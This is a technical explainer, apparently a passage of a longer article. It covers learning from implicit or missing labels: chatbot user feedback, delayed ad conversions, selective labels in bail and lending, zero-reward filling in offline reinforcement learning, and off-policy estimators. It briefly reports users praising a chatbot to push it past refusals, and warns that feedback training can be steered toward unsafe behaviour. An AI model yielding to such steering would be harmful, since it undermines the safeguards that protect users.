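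Positive feedback can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further.

They then tested whether such feedback improves a model by training towards praised replies and away from criticized ones, with mixed results. With data from the chatbot-comparison site LMSYS, one small model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Another's score on MT-Bench, a set of shorter questions, rose from 3.1 to 3.9.

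Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote each criticized reply, either with the complaint or from the original request alone, and the researchers then trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised one small model's MT-Bench score from 6.4 to 6.9 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows such requests less closely.

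Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is partly at fault. They had two models revise 1,000 criticized replies from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Liu and colleagues used AI judges for both benchmarks, so they may have missed real improvements.

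That argument relies on an automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on the real conversations the check agreed only weakly with human annotators. The check also measured whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. A correction that helps one user also doesn't always apply to others. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They estimate that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to all users who ask the same question.

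A newer method needs no verdict of good or bad. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recalculate how probable each word of its original reply would have been. For each token (a word or part of a word), the advantage is

log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

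with both probabilities also depending on the reply so far. If a user asks for a more formal email, "Hey" becomes less probable and gets a negative advantage. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely move, so the advantages are close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. An uninformative message then has almost no effect, and nobody has to choose a label for it.

An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five reported benchmarks after training on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt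 to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

An advantage of this kind of user feedback is that it comes from a wide variety of people. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that reward models did better when the data came from ten times as many users. Their best reward model was competitive with conventional ones trained on labelled preference pairs. It did worse than most of them on one standard benchmark, but better than all of them on a test designed to detect a preference for style over substance.

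But a reply that ends a conversation has no next message to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the selected WildChat data because they consisted of a single prompt and reply. Some of those users presumably had what they needed, and others had given up. Hearts are most common at the end of a conversation, so hearts and follow-up messages tend to cover different replies.

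## How should labels that arrive late, or that past decisions prevented, be treated?

Labels that are late and labels that will never arrive look the same in a table of data, but waiting fills in only the late ones. Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product next week, so a purchase missing from tomorrow's log may appear later. If a bank rejects a loan application, waiting doesn't help, because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

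### No purchase so far

In advertising, a conversion is a purchase or sign-up that follows a click. According to *Display advertising* (2017), the delay between click and conversion ranges from a few milliseconds to months. If no conversion has been recorded five days after a click, the label is therefore censored, meaning that a conversion may still come.

Dropping every click without a purchase would leave only positives, just as dropping every item without a "like" does. Recording those clicks as 0 is zero fill with a propensity that depends on how quickly people buy. The resulting estimate is therefore the true conversion rate multiplied by the share of conversions that have already arrived.

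In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle estimates the delay along with the conversion rate. Let p be the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase. The model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a share exp(−λt) of the eventual purchases is still to come t days after the click. A click has no purchase by then either because the user will never buy or because the user will buy later:

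P(no purchase by day t) = 1 − p + p·exp(−λt)

Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase (p = 0.10), with an average delay of ten days (λ = 0.1 per day). After five days, 61% of those purchases are still to come, so the probability that a click has no purchase yet is 0.90 + 0.061 = 0.961. A pipeline that counts every such click as a failure would put the conversion rate at 3.9% instead of 10%. The chance that a click with no purchase by day five converts later is 0.061 / 0.961, or 6.3%.

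The naive count can also rank advertisements wrongly. If a second advertisement converts only 6% of clicks but has λ = 0.5, its observed rate after five days is 5.5%, higher than the first advertisement's.

Training fits p and λ, both of which can depend on the user and the advertisement, to maximize the probability of the logged data. A purchase after d days contributes log p + log λ − λd to the log-likelihood. A click with no purchase after t days contributes log(1 − p + p·exp(−λt)). We can use the slope of this second expression with respect to p to calculate how strongly such a click lowers the estimate of p, compared with a click from a user who will certainly never buy.

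| Days since the click | Clicks with a purchase so far | Chance that a click without one converts later | Effect on p, relative to a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 37% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 3.9% | 61% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.6% | 94% |

A new click has no effect on p, as if the pipeline had dropped it, while a month-old click counts almost fully as a failure. Nobody has to choose a day to switch from one rule to the other.

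The weak point is the assumed shape of the delays. A low conversion rate after five days could mean that few people want the product or that buyers take their time, and the model tells these apart by extrapolating from the delays it has seen. Real delays often don't follow an exponential curve. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) describes an advertising dataset in which 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. If that period is 30 days, about a third of all conversions are still to come after a week. An exponential curve that matched the first day would predict that only 0.2% are still to come.

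### Fake negatives at Twitter

Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, describe a model that Twitter trained continuously to predict clicks on video advertisements, releasing a new version every ten minutes. The pipeline added each advertisement to the training data as a negative as soon as a user saw it, without waiting for a possible click. If the user later clicked, the pipeline added a second copy with a positive label. By then the model had already trained on the first copy, which Ktena and colleagues call a fake negative.

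If users click on 100 of 1,000 advertisements, the training data contains 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, so the model learns a click rate of 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. When the true rate is p, it learns b = p / (1 + p). This keeps advertisements in the right order but understates high rates the most. A true rate of 2% becomes 1.96%, while a true rate of 50% becomes 33%. These errors matter because advertisers often pay per click, so the platform needs the click rate to work out what showing an advertisement is worth.

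One correction trains the model as usual and then converts its output b to p = b / (1 − b). Another changes the weights during training to 1 + p for each positive and (1 − p)(1 + p) for each negative, where p is the model's current estimate. In the example, the positives then have a total weight of 110 and the negatives 990, which gives the correct 10%. Neither correction needs a model of the delay. Both assume that every click eventually reaches the training data, and neither accounts for the newest advertisements having contributed only negatives so far.

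Twitter tested the corrections on live traffic for a week. Compared with uncorrected training, weighting raised revenue per thousand requests by 55%, and converting the output raised it by 54%. A version of the positive-unlabelled loss used for recommender clicks raised it by 37% but became unstable within two days, probably because a flexible model can lower that loss without limit. Twitter ignored advertisers' budgets when choosing what to show in the test, so the gains in normal operation may have been smaller.

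Ktena and colleagues also tested Chapelle's loss, but only on stored data. They measured how much each model reduced the prediction loss compared with always predicting the average click rate. With a neural network, the reduction was 7.8% for uncorrected training, 12.1% for Chapelle's loss and 13.6% for converting the output.

### Is it better to wait?

Waiting makes labels more accurate, but the model then learns from older data. In a further experiment on stored data, Ktena and colleagues trained ordinary models on labels collected one hour or nine hours after each advertisement appeared. The one-hour wait reduced loss by 8.0%, and the nine-hour wait reduced it by 11.2%. Weighted training with no wait reduced it by 11.5%, so waiting nine hours gave nearly all of the same improvement over the one-hour model. Fresh data may help more in live use, since Twitter found internally that even a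 five-minute delay in updating the model could do considerable damage.

Purchases make the choice harder, because a pipeline that waits 30 days for complete labels trains on month-old clicks. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe how Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, predicts conversions within 30 days from labels that are one hour old. Their method rests on an identity:

P(conversion within 1 hour) = P(conversion within 30 days) × share of those conversions that arrive within 1 hour

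If the system knows the last factor, it can train the 30-day prediction on one-hour labels. It estimates that factor from the delays of new conversions, but a change in traffic can distort the estimate. Suppose half of all conversions come on the day of the click and half come ten days later. If today's clicks will lead to 300 conversions and clicks from ten days ago to 100, today's arrivals include 150 with no delay and 50 with a ten-day delay. From the raw counts, the system would estimate that 75% of conversions are immediate. TWICE divides each group by the number of conversions expected from that day's clicks, which gives the correct 50% for both groups (150 out of 300 and 50 out of 100).

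Li and colleagues measured how much of the gap between training on one-hour labels and training on complete 30-day labels each method closed. Measured by prediction loss, TWICE closed about 90% of the gap on both a public dataset and Kuaishou's own. Chapelle's model closed 24% on the public dataset and 5% on Kuaishou's. The gap was small on the public data, where complete labels raised the chance of scoring a random converting click above a random non-converting one from 83.5% to 84.3%.

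In an eight-day live test, Kuaishou found that TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1% over a system that already corrected for delays. Twitter's much larger gain of 55% was measured against a system with no correction.

Cursor may face a similar choice if longer tasks make it wait several hours for feedback instead of less than one. It releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, which keeps the model in training nearly the same as the one that produced the code. With longer waits, more of the feedback would be about a version that Cursor has already replaced. But Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because users will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

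### Capped values and unrecorded values

If a click hasn't yet led to a purchase, we know that any purchase must take longer than the time elapsed. The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958, uses similar information about amounts that hit a limit. For example, if a lender's online form accepts requests for up to $500, someone who wants $700 enters $500, so an entry of $500 means "at least $500".

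If the amounts applicants want are normally distributed with a mean of $400 and a standard deviation of $150, a quarter of applicants reach the $500 cap. Treating their entries as the amounts they want gives an average of $377, and dropping them gives $336. The Tobit model uses the probability density of each amount below the cap and, for each entry at the cap, the probability of wanting $500 or more. With enough data, this recovers the $400 average if the amounts are in fact normally distributed. The same reasoning applies when a length limit stops a model and the number of steps it would have needed is unknown.

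A rejected applicant might have repaid everything or nothing, and the rejection shows only the lender's judgment. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) therefore marks such outcomes as "not observed" instead of giving them a number. To learn anything about them, an analyst has to make assumptions about the decision that prevented the label.

### Defendants whom no judge released

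*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gives this problem its name. Its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases them before trial, so this outcome is missing for defendants kept in jail. Records of reoffending have the same gap.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants learns how often people fail to return given that a judge chose to release them. This can differ greatly from the rate for everyone with the same recorded features. Suppose half the defendants in a group with the same recorded features have family in court, which the records don't mention. If released, 10% of the defendants with family present would fail to return, compared with 40% of the others. If judges release only those with family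 present, the recorded failure rate for the group is 10%, but it would be 25% if they released everyone.

The same paper argues that standard corrections suit such data poorly. Inverse-propensity weighting needs every kind of case to have some chance of a label, but judges withhold release from the people they expect to fail. The paper's proposed alternative fills in a bad outcome where many experts consistently reject the same kind of case. This implicit negative is justified only if the experts are right when they agree.

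Lakkaraju and colleagues compare a model with human judges using a method called contraction, which relies on differences in how lenient the judges are. Suppose courts assign cases to judges at random, and two judges have 1,000 cases each. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 110 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 80 fail to return. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 with the highest predicted risk under the model. If 60 of those 200 had failed to return, 50 failures remain among 700 releases, so the model does better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

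Contraction can work even when the records omit some of what the judges saw, because random assignment makes the two caseloads similar. But it can only test rules that are at least as strict as the most lenient judge. It also doesn't reward a model for identifying defendants whom that judge should have released.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that contraction, applied to bail data, showed that algorithms outperformed some judges. It calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a label exists but not what it would be. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on current heuristics and testing their methods in a real criminal justice setting.

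Without such variation between judges, the data may support only a range. In the strict judge's caseload, 80 released defendants failed to return and 300 stayed in jail. If the judge had released everyone, between 80 and 380 would have failed to return. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only partial answers when judges may know things that aren't in the records. To get exact answers, it assumes that labels are missing at random (MAR) and that every kind of case has some chance of release.

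### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman's 1979 model tries to correct for unrecorded influences on the decision. It has one equation for the decision and another for the outcome. In lending, a loan officer might notice signs of reliability that the application form leaves out, which would affect both approval and repayment. Heckman's model assumes that the unrecorded influences in the two equations follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Among approved applicants, the average outcome is then

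average outcome = prediction from recorded features + ρσ · φ(a) / Φ(a)

Here σ is the spread of the unrecorded influences on the outcome, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution functions of the standard normal distribution. The approval score a is chosen so that Φ(a) is the chance of approval. The last fraction is large when approval is unlikely, because an applicant with a weak record needs strong unrecorded qualities to get a loan.

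Suppose the outcome is the lender's profit on a loan, with ρ = 0.5 and σ = $100. For applicants with a 90% chance of approval, the fraction is 0.195, so those approved bring in about $10 more than the average for all similar applicants. For applicants with a 10% chance, the fraction is 1.755 and the difference is about $88. An analyst first estimates each applicant's chance of approval from all applications, then fits profit on the approved loans with the fraction as an extra variable. The fraction's coefficient estimates ρσ, and dropping that term after fitting gives a prediction for every applicant.

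The correction relies heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. In practice it also needs a factor that affects approval but not repayment, such as which officer handled the application. Otherwise the extra variable the correction adds is a function of the same features that predict profit, and its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

### An experiment with rejected borrowers

Reject inference is lenders' name for methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on small loans in Spain. The lender, Monedo, had records of 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. It had approved another 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have turned down. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the ordinary approved loans and 66%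 of the randomly approved ones.

The researchers trained a model with each method and used it to choose the safest 20% to 40% of the randomly approved applicants. The table gives the average share of bad loans among those chosen.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Main assumption | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Recorded features explain the decisions (MAR) | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | None would have repaid | 31.4% |
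| Label them with a model trained on approved loans | That model also works for rejected applicants | 24.6% |
| Do the same, but raise their assumed risk | The lender can guess how much riskier they are | 24.0% |
| Reweight approved loans to resemble all applicants | MAR, and every kind of applicant has some chance of approval | 23.5% |
| Heckman's model, two-step version | Unrecorded influences are jointly normal | 23.8% |
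| Label only a selected subset | The predicted labels in that subset are mostly right | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad performed worst, even though most of them probably were bad. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the samples are comparable, about 73% to 84% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so the label would be wrong for roughly one in five. These errors teach the model to repeat the old decisions, but a better model would gain partly by finding the good borrowers whom the old one rejected.

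Only the last method in the table, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, did clearly better than ignoring the rejected applicants. It filters these applicants and then labels only some of those that remain. Most of the gain came from the filtering. The researchers found that when all the rejected applicants were labelled, the added noise outweighed the reduction in bias.

Heckman's model made almost no difference, and a version for yes-or-no outcomes raised the share of bad loans to 30.2%. Monedo approved loans automatically, so its decisions probably depended almost entirely on recorded features, which leaves little for Heckman's model to correct. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues replaced some automatic decisions with ones based on a hidden feature. Heckman's model performed poorly when few decisions were replaced, but it outperformed their method once more than about 20% were.

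The missing labels harmed testing more than training. In another simulation, when the researchers tested a model on previously accepted applicants, the loans it approved seemed to go bad 1.4% of the time, but the true figure for new applicants was 21%. To correct for this, they include rejected applicants in the test, draw a label for each at random according to the applicant's estimated risk, and average the results over many draws. This works better than leaving rejected applicants out, even when the risk estimates are poor.

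Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that, on an average loan of $375, better training adds about $3 of profit and using better tests to decide how many applicants to approve adds $29. These estimates depend on assumed interest rates and losses. To check the methods against real repayments, they needed the loans approved at random, about 1,300 of which went bad.

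## When can unlabelled experience safely be given a reward of zero?

Labelling every rejected borrower as bad gave the worst results in Kozodoi and colleagues' test. But an equally crude rule often works in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave every step without a reward the lowest reward the task allows, usually zero. This often worked at least as well as predicting the missing rewards.

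### Why unlabelled steps are useful at all

Suppose a robot has to learn to cut an onion. It has a small set of recorded attempts with rewards, and a large set of recordings without rewards that show it picking up onions or cutting carrots. Each recorded step consists of a situation, an action and the situation that followed, so even a step without a reward shows what the robot's movements lead to.

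In a maze where only the goal earns a reward, zero is the correct reward for every step that doesn't reach the goal. Unlabelled steps can also help the algorithm learn. They may show how to reach a corridor, while labelled steps may show that the corridor leads to the goal. The algorithm can combine the two because it values each step partly by where it leads.

The zeros do harm where the true reward is above zero. If a fraction f of an action's records have labels and the action's true reward is r, the average recorded reward is f·r. This is the same as zero fill with f as the propensity.

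### Reward bias against sampling error

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the learned policy performs, which holds with high probability:

performance of the learned policy ≥ performance of the recorded behaviour − reward bias − sampling error + improvement

The recorded behaviour is the mixture of policies that produced the labelled and unlabelled data together. The improvement term is the gain that the algorithm requires before it departs from that behaviour. The cost of the wrong labels is

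reward bias = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ (d_data − d_learned) · (1 − f) · r

The sum runs over every combination of situation and action. The two d terms are the shares of steps that the recorded behaviour and the learned policy spend on that combination, and (1 − f)·r is the reward hidden by the zeros. Bias therefore does harm when the learned policy moves away from steps whose rewards are hidden. The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

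Sampling error comes from having too few records to judge what an action leads to. It grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Adding unlabelled data with zero rewards reduces this error but may bias the rewards, so it helps when the reduction in error is larger than the added bias. Yu and colleagues identify three such cases.

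In the first case, labels are missing uniformly, as when someone labels a random tenth of the data. The labelled fraction f is then 0.1 everywhere, so filling in zeros multiplies every expected reward by 0.1. The best policy stays the same, and adding the unlabelled data only helps.

In the second case, the unlabelled data is poor. Its true rewards are close to zero anyway, so the labels are nearly right.

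The third case is a long task with a lot of unlabelled data. Reward bias grows in proportion to the number of steps that matter, but sampling error grows with the square of that number. In a task with 100 steps, having 10,000 times as many records cuts sampling error to a hundredth of its former size, and this reduction can outweigh a substantial bias.

Zeros are a bad choice when the labelled data is already varied or when there is too little unlabelled data to reduce sampling error much. The guarantee is also only relative to the combined recorded behaviour, so adding a million steps of poor behaviour lowers the standard that the learned policy has to meet.

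### The scores

Yu and colleagues tested these predictions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. They used 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones, taken from an expert, a mediocre ("medium") policy or random movement. A score of 100 roughly matches the expert. The reweighted version also uses zeros but gives more weight to unlabelled steps whose estimated value is high compared with the labelled ones.

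| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros | Zeros, reweighted | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
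| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero rewards fail most clearly when medium labelled data is combined with random unlabelled data. True rewards for the random steps would have raised the score from 28.7, the result with labelled data alone, to 38.9, but zeros lowered it to 9.9. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, zeros also scored below the labelled data alone, but true rewards scored almost the same as zeros, so the zero labels did not cause the drop.

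The last row is more surprising, because the expert steps deserved high rewards and got zero. Yu and colleagues explain that their algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so good behaviour in the data helps even when the rewards are wrong. Much of the gain in that row probably comes from imitating the expert. The gain also depended on the amount of data. Zero rewards gave a score of 81.8 with 100,000 unlabelled expert steps but only 10.0 with 10,000, where true rewards still gave 71.9.

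Zeros had their largest advantage over predicted rewards in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. In a medium-sized maze, the robot scored 82.7 with zeros, 17.2 with the labelled data alone and 0.0 with a reward model. In a large maze, the scores were 33.1, 0.7 and 0.0. Yu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had too few labels to generalize from. A further test on Hopper supports this: doubling the labelled expert data to 20,000 steps raised the reward model's score from 51.7 to 96.7, close to the 99.2 with zeros.

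They also offer a reason why zeros may be safer than predicted rewards. A policy searches for actions with high recorded rewards, so it tends to find the ones that a reward model has overrated. If zero is the lowest possible reward, labelling an action with zero can't overstate its value.

### Were the zeros really wrong?

Zero rewards can work well even when most of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task, which makes zero the wrong label for much of it. Yu and colleagues checked whether these results depended on most unlabelled steps being failures, using Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens and closes a door and a drawer. The data for each task came partly from the other three, and about 60% of this borrowed data counted as successful. Zeros still gave an average success rate of 56%, compared with 41% for a reward model, 33% for the labelled data alone and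 59% for true rewards.

The 60% average obscures a failure on one task, closing the door. In the other tasks the door usually starts out closed, so 99% of the data borrowed for this task counted as successful without the arm doing anything. Almost every zero was therefore wrong, and the policy trained with zeros succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 99% with the reward model.

In another test, the researchers filtered the borrowed data so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it was successful. With its rewards set to zero, the average success rates were 21%, 54% and 57%. More successful data added more wrong labels but also more useful behaviour, which mattered more. At 5%, nearly all the labels were right, but the policy did worse than with the labelled data alone.

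### Predicting rewards cautiously

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that more data doesn't remove the error in the labels. With N₀ labelled and N₁ unlabelled steps, and rewards of zero or more, the average error is

N₁ / (N₀ + N₁) · (average true reward of the unlabelled steps)

If two thirds of the steps are unlabelled and their true rewards average 0.6, giving them a reward of zero creates an average error of 0.4 across all steps. Collecting ten times as much labelled and unlabelled data doesn't change this error. But sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, so in a large enough dataset the wrong labels may become the main problem.

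This result is correct, but it measures the size of the error, not its effect on the policy. Even when labels are missing uniformly, the average error persists, but it shrinks all rewards by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change. The error matters when labels are missing at different rates for good and bad actions.

Hu and colleagues instead predict each missing reward and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. They train ten reward models on the labelled data and compare their predictions for each unlabelled step. In its basic form, the rule is

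reward = max(average prediction − k · standard deviation of the predictions, 0)

Suppose k is 2. If the ten models predict 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the step gets a reward of 0.4. If the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.4, the result is −0.2, so the step gets 0. With k = 0 the method is ordinary reward prediction, and with a very large k it assigns zero wherever the models' predictions differ. In practice, Hu and colleagues start from the lowest of the ten predictions instead of the average, and set k automatically. They use a larger k the further the average predicted reward of the unlabelled data falls below that of the labelled data.

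They also prove a bound with two error terms for a simplified setting in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The first term concerns what actions lead to, and unlabelled data reduces it. The second concerns the rewards and depends only on the labelled data, because unlabelled steps provide no new information about how good an outcome is.

The table shows some of the results for Hopper and for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled steps.

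| Robot | Labelled / unlabelled data | Zeros | Plain prediction | Cautious prediction | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium / medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Expert / random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random / expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Expert / random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random / expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

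Cautious prediction did best in four of these five rows. Zeros did best in the fifth, which combined expert labels with random unlabelled data on Hopper, as the second favourable case would suggest. On Meta-World, cautious prediction also beat both plain prediction and zeros on average. In a set of maze tasks, it was clearly better than plain zeros, but Yu and colleagues' reweighted zeros were slightly better than cautious prediction in one of the four settings and much better in another.

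One result contradicts the earlier experiments. With random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, zeros scored 95.9 on Hopper in Yu and colleagues' test but 4.3 in Hu and colleagues'. The amount of unlabelled data can't fully explain the gap, since Yu and colleagues still got 81.8 with 100,000 unlabelled steps. But Hu and colleagues had five times as many labelled random steps and used a different learning algorithm, which imitates recorded actions more strongly when their estimated value is higher. Since the random steps kept their true rewards while the expert steps got zero, this algorithm may have imitated the random steps more strongly.

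Cautious prediction also beat true rewards in all five rows, by a wide margin in some. More accurate labels therefore did not reliably produce better policies in these tests, so the scores don't measure how well each method recovered the missing rewards.

### When zero isn't the lowest reward

All these experiments depend on zero, or whatever value replaces it, being the lowest possible reward. Yu and colleagues note that a developer can always shift the rewards so that zero is the lowest. In a test with a walking robot whose rewards varied at every step, they gave unlabelled data the lowest reward found in the labelled data. The average return was 797, compared with 927 for the labelled data alone and 1,029 with reweighting.

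Adding the same number to every reward is harmless if every attempt has the same number of steps, because each total changes by the same amount. If attempts can end early, adding 1 to each step's reward favours long attempts, and subtracting 1 favours short ones. To avoid this, the pipeline would also have to shift the rewards for the imaginary steps after an attempt ends, but most code implicitly gives those steps a reward of zero.

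Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this zero reward distorts imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from given rewards. In the methods they studied, a classifier called a discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps that look more like the expert's. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

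The first formula gives a positive reward for every further step and zero for the end, so the agent gains by prolonging the attempt, which is called survival bias. The second gives a negative reward for every step, so the agent gains by ending the attempt quickly, even by failing.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the first problem in a world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. For an ideal discriminator comparing these two paths, D is 1/2 for the step from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If γ is 0.99, the totals are

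expert's path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

path with one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent earns more reward by looping, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert would not do.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues ran Hopper with an untrained discriminator that output D = 0.5 at every step, so the agent earned the same positive reward for each step it stayed upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing a demonstration and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. On a robot-arm task that required speed, the same reward formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

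Their remedy is to add an explicit "ended" state to the data and let the discriminator learn its reward, which is high if experts reach the end quickly and low if they avoid it. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a single "ended" state doesn't distinguish success from failure in tasks that can end in either. The remedy also applies only to real endings, not to attempts that a time limit cuts short.

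### The zero hidden in old logs

Inverse-propensity estimates of a new policy's reward from an old policy's log also implicitly give zero reward to anything outside the log. The estimate is the average of w·r over the log, where r is the logged reward and w is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's.

Suppose an old policy chose between actions A and B by tossing a fair coin. In ten rounds it chose A seven times, with four successes, and B three times, with two. For the policy "always A", each A record has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each B record has a weight of 0. The table compares two reward scales.

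| Policy | Success = 1, failure = 0 | Success = 0, failure = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 × 2 / 10 = 0.8 | −3 × 2 / 10 = −0.6 |
| Always B | 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4 | −1 × 2 / 10 = −0.2 |

A has the higher estimate on the first scale and B on the second, although the scales differ only by a constant. This happens because the coin picked A more often than expected in this log. The weights for "always A" average 1.4 and those for "always B" average 0.6, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the estimates by 1.4 and 0.6. Over many repeated logs, both averages would be 1 and the constant would cancel out, but a developer has only one log.

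The problem is worse when an algorithm searches through many policies, because it can find one whose weights happen to inflate its estimated reward. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this propensity overfitting. An example adapted from theirs has 100 kinds of input and 100 possible outputs, and the old policy chose outputs at random. The right output gets a reward of 2 and any other gets 1. If the log contains each input at most once, a policy that repeats the logged outputs has a weight of 100 on every record. Its estimated reward is at least 100, although no policy's true reward can exceed 2.

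Their self-normalised estimator uses the same remedy as for ratings, dividing by the sum of the weights:

estimated reward = Σ w·r / Σ w

In the coin example, normalising gives 4/7 = 0.57 for A and 2/3 = 0.67 for B. On the second scale both estimates fall by 1, so B stays ahead. In this simple case the estimate equals the average reward over the rounds in which the old policy took the same action, so normalising drops the other rounds instead of counting them as zero. The small bias from normalising disappears as the log grows.

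Swaminathan and Joachims compared the two estimators on four classification datasets. In one, called TMC, each item had 22 yes-or-no labels, and the policy that produced the log got 3.4 of them wrong on average. When the losses were all zero or higher, the policy trained with the ordinary estimator got 17.3 labels wrong, which is worse than guessing. Its average weight was 0.000, so it had learned to avoid the logged outputs almost entirely. When the losses were shifted to zero or below, as the researchers recommend for this estimator, the average weight was 2.8 and the policy got 2.15 labels wrong. The policy trained with the self-normalised estimator got 2.07 or 2.08 wrong, depending on the shift.

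A related correction makes the fill value explicit. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) develops an estimator that averages β + w·(r − β) over the log, so a record with zero weight contributes β instead of 0. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove that in large samples self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the new policy's true average reward. The best β, which is the covariance of w and w·r divided by the variance of w, gives an error at least as small. In the coin example, the two values of β are equal. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a convenient choice for very small logs.

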